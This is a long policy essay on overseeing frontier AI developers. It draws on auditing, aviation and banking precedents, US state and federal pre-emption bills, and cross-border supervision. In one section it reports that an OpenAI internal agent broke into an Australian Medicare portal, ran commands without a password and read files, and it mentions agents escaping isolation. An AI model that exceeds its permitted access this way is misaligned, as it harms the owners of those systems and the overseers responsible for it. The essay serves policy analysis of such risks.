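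The government may also hesitate to punish an auditor. In 2005 American prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG, one of the four big accounting firms left after Arthur Andersen's collapse, over illegal tax shelters. They settled for $456 million instead of bringing charges that might have destroyed the firm, partly because they didn't want to leave only three big firms. A commission that had licensed only two or three AI verifiers would have the same worry, and revoking a verifier's licence would also harm developers that relied on it and had done nothing wrong.

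*A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (Carvão, Atir and Ancheva, 2025), a similar proposal informed by interviews with 49 industry leaders, policymakers and congressional staff, concedes that the audit market it calls for does not exist yet. It also calls for continual evaluation of the auditors, to avoid "audit and process theater". Ball hopes that AI itself will make private bodies better at checking, for example by writing new tests automatically. METR found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models was useful, which suggests that this will take longer.

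Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verifiers, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper. Their arguments may still be right, but the best test of whether competing auditors tell the truth comes from factories in India.

### The trial in Gujarat

Gujarat requires factories with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measure the factories' emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year randomised trial, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

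Researchers worked with a regulator on 473 factories and randomly put about half under new rules. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians soon repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate air pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, much like the ambulance times that Bevan and Hood found in England. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more honest under the new ones, so the problem was mostly the old system's incentives rather than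 the auditors themselves.

Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the cut came from the worst polluters. The effect was moderate, but the researchers changed only who audited the factories and how.

The Gujarat experiment is unusually good evidence that a company should not choose and pay its own auditor. The old system there could fail without payment by result, because auditors who wanted to be hired again knew what factory owners wanted to hear. California's ban on payment by result therefore leaves the main problem in place. Illinois and the Accord also leave the hiring to the developer. All three resemble the half of the experiment that kept the old system, which went badly.

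A better law would make developers pay a levy into a fund controlled by the regulator, and the regulator would assign the auditors. The levy would support the common fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues want. Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than for pollution, since few organisations can do the work and each is good at different parts of it. But the regulator could still choose the auditors and rotate them.

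The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Repeat checks are also harder to apply to AI safety than to chimney emissions, because two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe, while a second technician can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. They would work best on factual questions, such as whether staff investigated an alert or how many of a set of planted violations the company's monitors caught.

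### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen shows how a respected private auditor can fail. It was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used partnerships to keep large debts out of its accounts, which Andersen had approved.

There had been several signs that Andersen's audits might be unreliable. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so a partner who challenged Enron's accounts risked losing the consulting work as well as the audit. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped Carl Bass, an internal expert who had repeatedly objected to Enron's accounts, from advising on them. In June the US Securities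 and Exchange Commission fined Andersen $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish company that had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. Andersen had signed the accounts even though its staff had found many of the errors.

Only the fees and the fine were public before Enron collapsed. An overseer with access to the auditor's internal records could have seen the rest, including Bass's removal, which was probably the clearest warning. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen, which had employed 85,000 people, had almost ceased to exist.

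Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a public board to inspect auditing firms, banned them from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. The White House Accord has a rough equivalent of the independent directors, but no equivalent of the inspectors or the ban. Accenture, which has both an evaluation contract and a joint business group with Anthropic, was Andersen's consulting arm until the two separated in 2000. Accenture had no part in the Enron audit, but the Enron scandal led Congress to ban this mixture of work for public companies.

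### Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades to check that new aircraft meet its rules. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation had also coincided with a very good safety record, which suggests it can work.

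In the 2000s, the FAA changed how it delegated certification work to Boeing. It had previously appointed individual Boeing engineers, who reported to the FAA. Under the new system, Boeing ran a unit that selected and managed the engineers. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

The aircraft's new features included software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful but left it dependent on a single sensor at a time, and key FAA officials did not know how much it had changed. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software in October 2018 and again in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

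In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator, and judged that the delay would have been catastrophic. Congressional investigators later found that several Boeing engineers with authority to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of engineers with this authority said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

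These engineers had almost everything that AI safety staff lack, including an agreed body of knowledge, long training and a legal duty to the public. These advantages were not enough when the company controlled their careers and their contact with the regulator. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who joins these units and protected their members' right to talk to the agency directly. By contrast, OpenAI requires its outside assessors to report employees who approach them.

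The survey may be the easiest part to copy. An overseer could ask safety staff and auditors every year, anonymously, whether anyone has pressed them to change a finding. This would cost very little and would not require developers to reveal secrets about their models. But the answers should go straight to the overseer, since Boeing had the survey results for more than two years before the second crash.

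## Choosing between one overseer and several

European and Canadian regulators could have rejected the 737 MAX, but they accepted it based largely on the FAA's work, and the FAA relied on Boeing. Several overseers approved the aircraft, but most of what they knew came from its manufacturer. A government that divides the oversight of AI developers among several agencies could easily have the same problem.

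### The case for one body

The main reason to have a single agency is that few people understand frontier models well enough to examine a developer. With the staff of 120 examiners suggested earlier, one agency could assign 20 to each of six developers. If three agencies split that staff equally, each would have fewer than seven examiners per developer and would also need its own biologists, security specialists and protected computers.

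A single agency also makes it clear whom to blame. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards may not make a nuclear site safer. Guards may relax because they assume somebody else is watching, and managers may take more risks because they trust the backup. Each extra guard is also another person who might steal the material. At OpenAI, several teams each knew some of the relevant facts before the Hugging Face breach, but none stopped it. Separate agencies could fail in the same way.

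Developers' secrets are also easier to protect when only one agency holds them. If each agency has a 2% chance per year of losing the secrets to a spy, the chance that at least one of three agencies loses them in a year is nearly 6%.

### The case for several

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the American political scientist Martin Landau, opens with his plane making an emergency landing. The rudder was faulty, but the pilot compensated with other parts of the aircraft. Administrative reformers at the time saw overlapping agencies as waste, and Landau thought they were removing this kind of protection. An organisation can be much more reliable than any of its parts if the parts fail independently. He pointed out that the US Constitution is full of duplication, including two chambers of Congress and a layer of state governments.

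With several overseers, one can impose a requirement that another has dropped. For example, President Trump cancelled the federal reporting requirement in January 2025, but he could not stop California from passing its own, which took effect a year later.

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, defended a broader idea called polycentric governance, in which many partly independent bodies handle the same problem under shared rules. In the 1970s, when many experts wanted to merge small American police departments, she and her colleagues compared departments of different sizes. Small and medium-sized ones did at least as well as large ones in similar neighbourhoods, often at lower cost, though larger organisations had the advantage in services such as crime laboratories. These findings are only a loose guide to AI, because no state official knows a model in a distant data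 centre the way a local police officer knows the streets. Much of AI oversight looks more like laboratory work, so it may also favour larger organisations.

Several overseers are also harder to capture, since a company that wins over one still has to deal with the others. But this protection only works if the company can't choose among them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, an American lender could change its federal supervisor by changing its charter, and the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. That office got more than a tenth of its fee income from Washington Mutual. The federal deposit insurer, the bank's backup supervisor, was more worried about the bank, but the thrift office denied the insurer's examiners office space there and restricted their access to records. Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress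 abolished the thrift office. The insurer would have been a more useful backup if it had had its own legal right of access.

Britain merged its financial regulators into a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority, which supervised Northern Rock poorly before depositors rushed to withdraw their money in 2007. In 2013 the government split the authority into one body that oversees the safety of banks and another that oversees how they treat customers. A single AI agency that also handled privacy, jobs and the tone of chatbots' replies could neglect catastrophic risks in a similar way.

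### How much another overseer adds

Landau's condition about independence matters more than the number of overseers. Suppose that each overseer misses 30% of the serious problems at a developer. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that three of them all miss the same problem is

0.3³ = 0.027, or 2.7%

Now suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a source they share, such as the developer's own reports. If the developer leaves a problem out, none of the overseers will find it. The remaining 10 points are their own mistakes about the 80% of problems that the reports do reveal, so each overseer misses 10/80, or 12.5%, of those. If *m* is each overseer's total miss rate, *s* is the shared part and *n* is the number of overseers, together they miss

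*s* + (1 − *s*) × ((*m* − *s*) / (1 − *s*))^*n*

For three overseers, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20%.

| Overseers | Missed if mistakes are unrelated | Missed if 20 of the 30 points are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% |

When overseers rely on the same source, a second is still worth having, but a third adds almost nothing. Better evidence would help more. If direct access to logs cut the shared blind spot from 20 percentage points to 5, a single, equally careful overseer would miss about 17%, less than three overseers who only read reports. Three overseers with access to the logs would miss about 5%.

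These rates are invented, but overseers often share blind spots. METR and the UN panel both relied on what OpenAI disclosed about the Hugging Face breach. Overseers that use the same AI model to read transcripts would also share its errors. A legislature could make overseers more independent of one another by having one search the logs, another take confidential reports from staff and a third test the models.

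More overseers also mean more false alarms. If each of three overseers wrongly objects to 5% of safe training runs, and any of them can stop a run, together they will stop about 14% of safe runs. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts this to less than 1%, but they will miss about 22% of real problems, even if their mistakes are unrelated. Both rates are still lower than a single overseer's. A sensible compromise might be to let any overseer order a short pause and require two to agree on a long one.

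### How three systems divide the work

In the United States, no federal agency has overall charge of frontier developers. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that will coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that it will review how agencies find out about AI breaches and failures. The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what the federal government should do about AI.

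Under the announcement, the task force coordinates and advises but has no new powers over developers. None of its four named leaders comes from the Commerce Department, even though that department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. Developers cooperate with CAISI voluntarily. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a developer that lied about its safeguards, but it does not test or license models. The states have written most of the binding rules for frontier developers.

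An episode in June showed what can go wrong when no one in particular is responsible for emergencies. The government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, leaves open whether the decision was right. He objects that the problem apparently surprised officials, who then used powers Congress had not written for AI and gave the company no proper hearing.

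The European Union divides oversight by product. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems. A national authority would check a hospital's diagnostic tool, for example, even if the tool ran on a model that the AI Office supervised. If the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office can supervise both. Member states coordinate through a board, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Frontier developers therefore have one main overseer in the EU, which outside bodies can press to act.

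The United Kingdom divides AI oversight by industry. Under a 2023 policy, existing regulators apply common principles to AI in their own fields, such as banking, medical devices and communications. The AI Security Institute, part of the technology ministry, has most of the experts and tests frontier models by agreement with developers. It can't fine developers or block a release, because the legal powers belong to the regulators. Training and internal deployment don't belong to any particular industry, so they fall outside the regulators' fields.

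| Job | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | CAISI, if developers agree | AI Office | AI Security Institute, if developers agree |
| Receive developers' incident reports | States | AI Office, and national authorities where relevant | No single body |
| Order a frontier model off the market | No agency under a law written for AI | AI Office | No body with a general power |
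| Coordinate | Super Intelligence Force | Board of member states | Forum of four digital regulators |

### SB 53, RAISE and the fight over pre-emption

American politicians mostly argue about whether to have one overseer or several in terms of pre-emption, where a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The argument centres on two state laws.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. The summaries cover some of the work that product laws miss. But Bullock points out that a company can comply by publishing something vague, as he thinks xAI has done, and California has no realistic way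 to demand better.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It imposes duties similar to California's but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and it gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to write detailed rules. OpenAI would probably send New York much the same account of a breach as it sent California, so New York would add a faster deadline and another set of readers but little new evidence.

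Congress has so far refused to simply take AI regulation away from the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah legislative leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's frontier AI bill, which then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

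In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act that would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, it would turn CAISI into a regulatory agency with $100 million a year and the power to write rules. Licensed auditors would check large developers every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Developers that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas the state laws cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.

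Bullock considers this the best federal framework yet proposed, mainly because the federal government needs years to build expertise and should start before an emergency. Even so, he thinks the current draft would do more harm than good. He expects courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its text. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law forbade states to do. A state law on child safety in chatbots might be struck down for the same reason if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock worries even more that the freeze would block laws states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks may be clearer. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states also opposed the freeze.

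In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep general laws, rules for people who use AI and protections for children. Taken alone, the word "new" might leave the existing duties under SB 53 and RAISE in place but stop California from tightening them later.

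ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that pre-emption would start immediately and never expire, while the federal audit market would take years to set up. This seems like the most serious flaw, because Congress would remove state oversight as a backup before the federal system worked. A better version would delay pre-emption until the first federal audits were complete.

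The FRONTIER Act would, however, make an order from the commerce secretary the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. The secretary would have to justify the order at a fast hearing if the developer asked for one, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, so Congress would have to reconcile the two bills if it wanted to pass both.

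On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build new models, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The full text had not appeared by late November. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which helps Trahan's version, but Trump could still veto it.

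| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Nearly all laws aimed specifically at AI | Ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties on developers in three areas | No expiry date |
| Trahan's outline (November 2026) | Laws less protective than the federal one | Text not yet published |

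If federal law sets a floor, someone must decide whether a state's law is more protective. A state might demand reports within 72 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident than the federal law does. If a federal agency decides, its answer may change with the presidency. California, for example, needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency to set stricter car emission rules than the national ones. The agency granted one in 2013, withdrew part of it in 2019 under a new president and restored it in 2022 under another. Courts would rule more consistently but take longer. Congress could avoid many of these disputes by listing the kinds of state law that remain in force.

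### The cost of many rulebooks

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act defended a single standard when they introduced the bill, and one co-sponsor, Scott Peters, contrasted that standard with a "fifty-state patchwork". A patchwork is a real burden if two states' rules conflict, or if a small company has to hire lawyers in every state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers AI laws in general, so it is very little help in judging what SB 53 costs a company as large as OpenAI.

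Frontier developers face a fairly small patchwork of state laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, the three main state laws closely resemble one another and let developers meet some state duties by following equivalent or stricter federal standards. A common reporting form would further reduce the burden without reducing any regulator's powers.

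This similarity also weakens the polycentric argument for leaving oversight to the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories, but finds that the strictest bills failed while more modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. If states copy one another's laws, and those laws copy industry practice, the states are running nearly the same experiment. Their independence from the president is probably more valuable than the variety of their rules.

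### Risks that several companies share

An overseer that examines developers separately can overlook a weakness they all have. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of a serious loss of control this year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that it happens to all five is about one in 300 million. If the only cause is a flaw in monitoring software that all five use, the chance is one in 50. An accurate inspection of any one developer would find a 2% risk in both cases.

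*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a government clearing-house to look for such links. Developers, testers and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control in a standard format. The clearing-house would send urgent reports to specialist groups and compare the developers' cloud providers, training data, tests and software for running agents. It would raise an alarm if, for example, the same way around a model's safeguards worked on two companies' models within a set period.

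Under the proposal, safety requirements would increase with a model's potential for damage, measured roughly as

*C* × *A* × *R*

where *C* is the computing used in training, *A* is how independently the model can act and *R* is how many people and systems it can affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1. Requirements would also tighten for everyone when capabilities across the industry rose unusually fast.

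The formula gives an *R* near zero to a model that its developer has isolated from the outside world, so the model looks almost harmless. That score is misleading if the isolation fails, as it did with OpenAI's agents. The proposal would therefore set a small minimum *R* for very capable models and require the score to be recalculated whenever a model's reach changes. But someone would have to tell the coordinator about the change, and in this case OpenAI itself was slow to find out.

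A clearing-house might still have helped in 2026 by making every developer search for a new kind of failure as soon as one of them reported it. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April, a month before OpenAI's agents started their message board, but Anthropic did not yet know about its incidents, so a clearing-house would have had no report to pass on to OpenAI.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* acknowledges that nobody has AI data equivalent to what bank regulators spent decades collecting to measure links between banks. AI also has no counterpart to a central bank that can lend in a panic, so acting early matters more. In the American version, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive the reports and CAISI would assess them, but neither can currently require developers to report incidents.

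The proposal also considers that the coordinator might become a danger. A government could use safety reports to spy on developers, force them to help its intelligence services or punish those it dislikes. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry plausible. The proposal suggests protections including a legal limit on what officials may do with the data, court review, and expiry dates that end the scheme unless the legislature renews it. The coordinator also wouldn't receive model weights or users' data, which would make it a less attractive target for spies.

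### Which functions to combine

A single overseer seems better when the work needs rare skills or a complete view of the industry, or when conflicting orders would be dangerous. Several seem better when the main risk is that one overseer would miss a problem or have a reason to ignore it.

| Function | One or several? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that need secret information or costly computing | One | Few experts, and fewer places from which secrets can leak |
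| Comparing incidents across companies | One | Nobody else has every company's reports |
| Long shutdown orders | One, with court review | The company needs to know whose order counts |
| Setting the format of reports | One | Developers can write one report for everybody |
| Checking whether safeguards work | Several, with different evidence | Separate checks catch different mistakes |
| Taking confidential reports from staff | Several | An employee can go elsewhere if one body does nothing |
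| Trying out new legal duties | Several | A bad rule does less damage in one state |
| Investigating serious accidents | At least two | The regulator may be partly to blame |

The United States separates its aviation regulator from its accident investigator. The FAA approves aircraft, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can criticise the FAA. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s because an investigator inside the transport department might have had to criticise its own superiors. An agency that had approved OpenAI's safeguards in the spring of 2026 would have faced the same conflict if it alone had investigated their failure in July.

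## Governing companies that work in several countries

The arrangements described so far mostly assume that the overseer and the developer are in the same country, which isn't true for most governments. People in Australia, Japan and Brazil use frontier models every day, but the leading companies train those models, and use them internally, in other countries.

An administrative hierarchy depends on territory because somebody has to be able to enforce its orders. International law lets a state make rules about some conduct abroad, especially conduct that does harm at home, but the state can mostly enforce those rules only within its own borders. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. An Australian inspector, for example, would have no right to enter OpenAI's headquarters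 in San Francisco. Courts also generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments.

| Part of the developer | What a host state can do by itself |
|---|---|
| Local office and staff | Search the office and question the staff, who may know little about research |
| Local sales | Set conditions, fine the company or ban the product |
| Local data centre | Inspect it or shut it down, though it may only serve customers |
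| Executives abroad | Invite them to come |
| Training abroad | Ask about it |
| Internal deployment abroad | Ask about it, even if the company's agents do damage in the host state |

The home state can regulate nearly all of this, and sometimes a good deal abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US government announced a licence requirement for shipments of advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in other countries' data centres. The requirement gives the US government a say in who can build a large AI data centre in Malaysia, a power the Malaysian government lacks over training runs in Texas.

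### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the event from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government released to parliament. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file.

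OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the model was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public products, and OpenAI wasn't selling it in Australia or anywhere else.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
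|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security faults | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs the portal notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the fault | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
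| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement reaches the public | 97 |

If Australia had already required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, as New York soon will, the rule would have removed less than a third of the 83-day delay. The 72 hours would have started when OpenAI knew of the breach, so a report would have been due by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before the email. Most of the remaining delay passed before OpenAI found the breach in its own records, which no Australian official had the power to search.

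The government's first account was also incomplete. In September Marles said the agent's contacts with three other public websites appeared "entirely normal". According to Information Age's timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website, before it turned to the Medicare portal.

A parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear, and an Australian committee has no practical way to compel someone in California. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew in instead and apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that he promised OpenAI would tell victims immediately in future and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting. Information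 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, and that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

Australia was partly responsible for the failure, because its systems hadn't detected the intrusion and the email sat unread for almost 36 hours. A host state can fix such problems without anyone's permission, and the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected system.

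It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that in early November the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. A government review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model they developed. Prosecutors would then presumably not have to prove that anyone at the company meant the agent to break in.

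### How bank supervisors divided the world

Banking supervisors faced a similar problem in 1974, when German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, at the end of the German working day. Banks elsewhere had already paid it German marks but never received the dollars they were due in New York, where it was still morning. The central banks of the main industrial countries set up a committee in Basel, Switzerland, which agreed on the Basel Concordat in 1975.

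The Concordat started from the rule that no foreign bank office should escape supervision. It then divided the work between the home supervisor, where the bank is based, and the host supervisor, where the office is:

- A branch is legally part of its parent, so the home supervisor had the main responsibility for its solvency, meaning whether the bank is worth more than it owes.
- A subsidiary is a separate local company, so its solvency was mainly a matter for the host.
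- The host also had the main responsibility for liquidity, meaning whether an office had enough cash to pay what was due.

Supervisors were also supposed to share information and allow inspections by the home authority. None of this was legally binding.

The collapse of Banco Ambrosiano of Milan in 1982 exposed a gap in the scheme. Its holding company in Luxembourg had borrowed heavily but wasn't legally a bank, so Luxembourg hadn't supervised it, and the Italian authorities refused to cover its debts. In 1983 the Basel committee revised the Concordat to say that the home supervisor should examine a banking group as a whole.

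The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed that making a home supervisor responsible for a whole banking group achieves little if no home supervisor is able to oversee it. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI in 1972, and it grew to operate in about 70 countries. A holding company in Luxembourg owned two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, while managers ran much of the business from London. Until 1987 the two banks had different auditors, which made it easier to hide losses by moving them from one to the other.

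Luxembourg was formally the home supervisor of BCCI's main bank, but almost all of the business was elsewhere. The Bank of England could see the London branches and relied on Luxembourg for the rest. In the late 1980s several of the bank's supervisors formed a college, a standing group that meets to share information about one bank. The college had no powers and no member in charge, and the fraud continued while it met. In 1991 the Bank of England commissioned a report from the auditors Price Waterhouse, which found fraud on an enormous scale, and on 5 July regulators in several countries closed the bank.

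The Basel committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards for supervising international banks. Every international bank should have a home authority that capably supervises the whole group, and the home and host authorities should both agree before the bank opens a foreign office. If the host authority thinks the home supervision is inadequate, it can restrict the office or refuse to let it open.

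### What carries over to AI

The 1992 test is the most useful part for AI, but almost every leading developer would fail it. No American agency has overall responsibility for frontier developers. China has a regulator that registers chatbots before public release, but its rules exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public. A host country that applied the banking standard strictly would have to shut out nearly all the best models, and few governments would dare to do that.

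The distinction between branches and subsidiaries in banking doesn't apply well to AI developers. A host country can require a bank to set up a local subsidiary with its own capital, which protects local depositors if the parent fails. A developer could set up an Australian company, but that company would sell access to the same model, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal would still have been running elsewhere.

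Reciprocity is also missing. The countries that agreed the Concordat were home to some banks and hosts to others, so each needed the others' cooperation and could offer its own in return. For frontier AI, nearly all the home supervisors would be American or Chinese. France, where Mistral is based, and Britain, where much of Google DeepMind's staff works, are partial exceptions. But Australia, for example, has no developer whose records it could share with American supervisors in exchange for access to OpenAI's.

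Still, host states could form a college without waiting for the US government. If OpenAI notified over 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour, each presumably learned mainly about its own case. A group of host regulators could have compared the notices and asked OpenAI about the pattern. The EU's AI Office would be the college's most useful member because of its legal powers, although confidentiality rules may limit what it could share. Apart from what the AI Office shared, a college without a home supervisor would depend on what the developer chose to send. BCCI's college shows that partly informed supervisors can meet for years without finding a fraud.

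### Conditions on market access

A host state can always decide what a company must do to sell there. Australia chose this route on 10 November, when Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the proposed duties for any frontier company that wants to operate in the country. It would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
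- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of its models
- report incidents rapidly
- publish its safety and security framework
- follow the standards as they change

The first duty applies to training in California, but only as a condition of doing business in Australia. The government plans to introduce a bill in parliament in 2027 but has not yet decided the penalties or which companies the law would cover. Piper Alderman points out that the announcement does not limit how officials may use the information in a company's incident reports. If the government also makes it a crime to fail to prevent harm, a company's lawyers would want to read every report before it is sent. The review recommended, however, exploring protections for those who report.

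Regulators have successfully used access to their markets to change products already on sale. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, added privacy notices and an age check, and returned about four weeks later. But companies sometimes keep a product out of a market instead. In 2024 Meta chose not to release in the EU a new model that could process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

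The size of the market decides how much a host can ask. If a developer would lose *V* a year by leaving one country, and *n* similar countries impose the same condition, a company that cares only about money will accept the condition when its yearly cost *C* satisfies

*n* × *V* > *C*

Suppose that leaving a mid-sized country would cost a developer $500 million a year. The developer would accept a $20 million audit to stay. If the country told it to slow its research worldwide, at a cost of $3 billion, it would leave unless at least seven such countries made the same demand. The EU can demand more on its own, and the AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, so that officials have someone local to deal with.

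A developer that leaves a country can still do damage there. If a developer left Australia, for example, its internal agents would have the same access to Australian websites as before, but Australia would have lost its main means of putting pressure on the developer.

The home state may also object. The US government had already criticised Australia for earlier rules on technology companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A host country can legally set conditions without American consent, but it may need that consent in practice if it depends on American trade.

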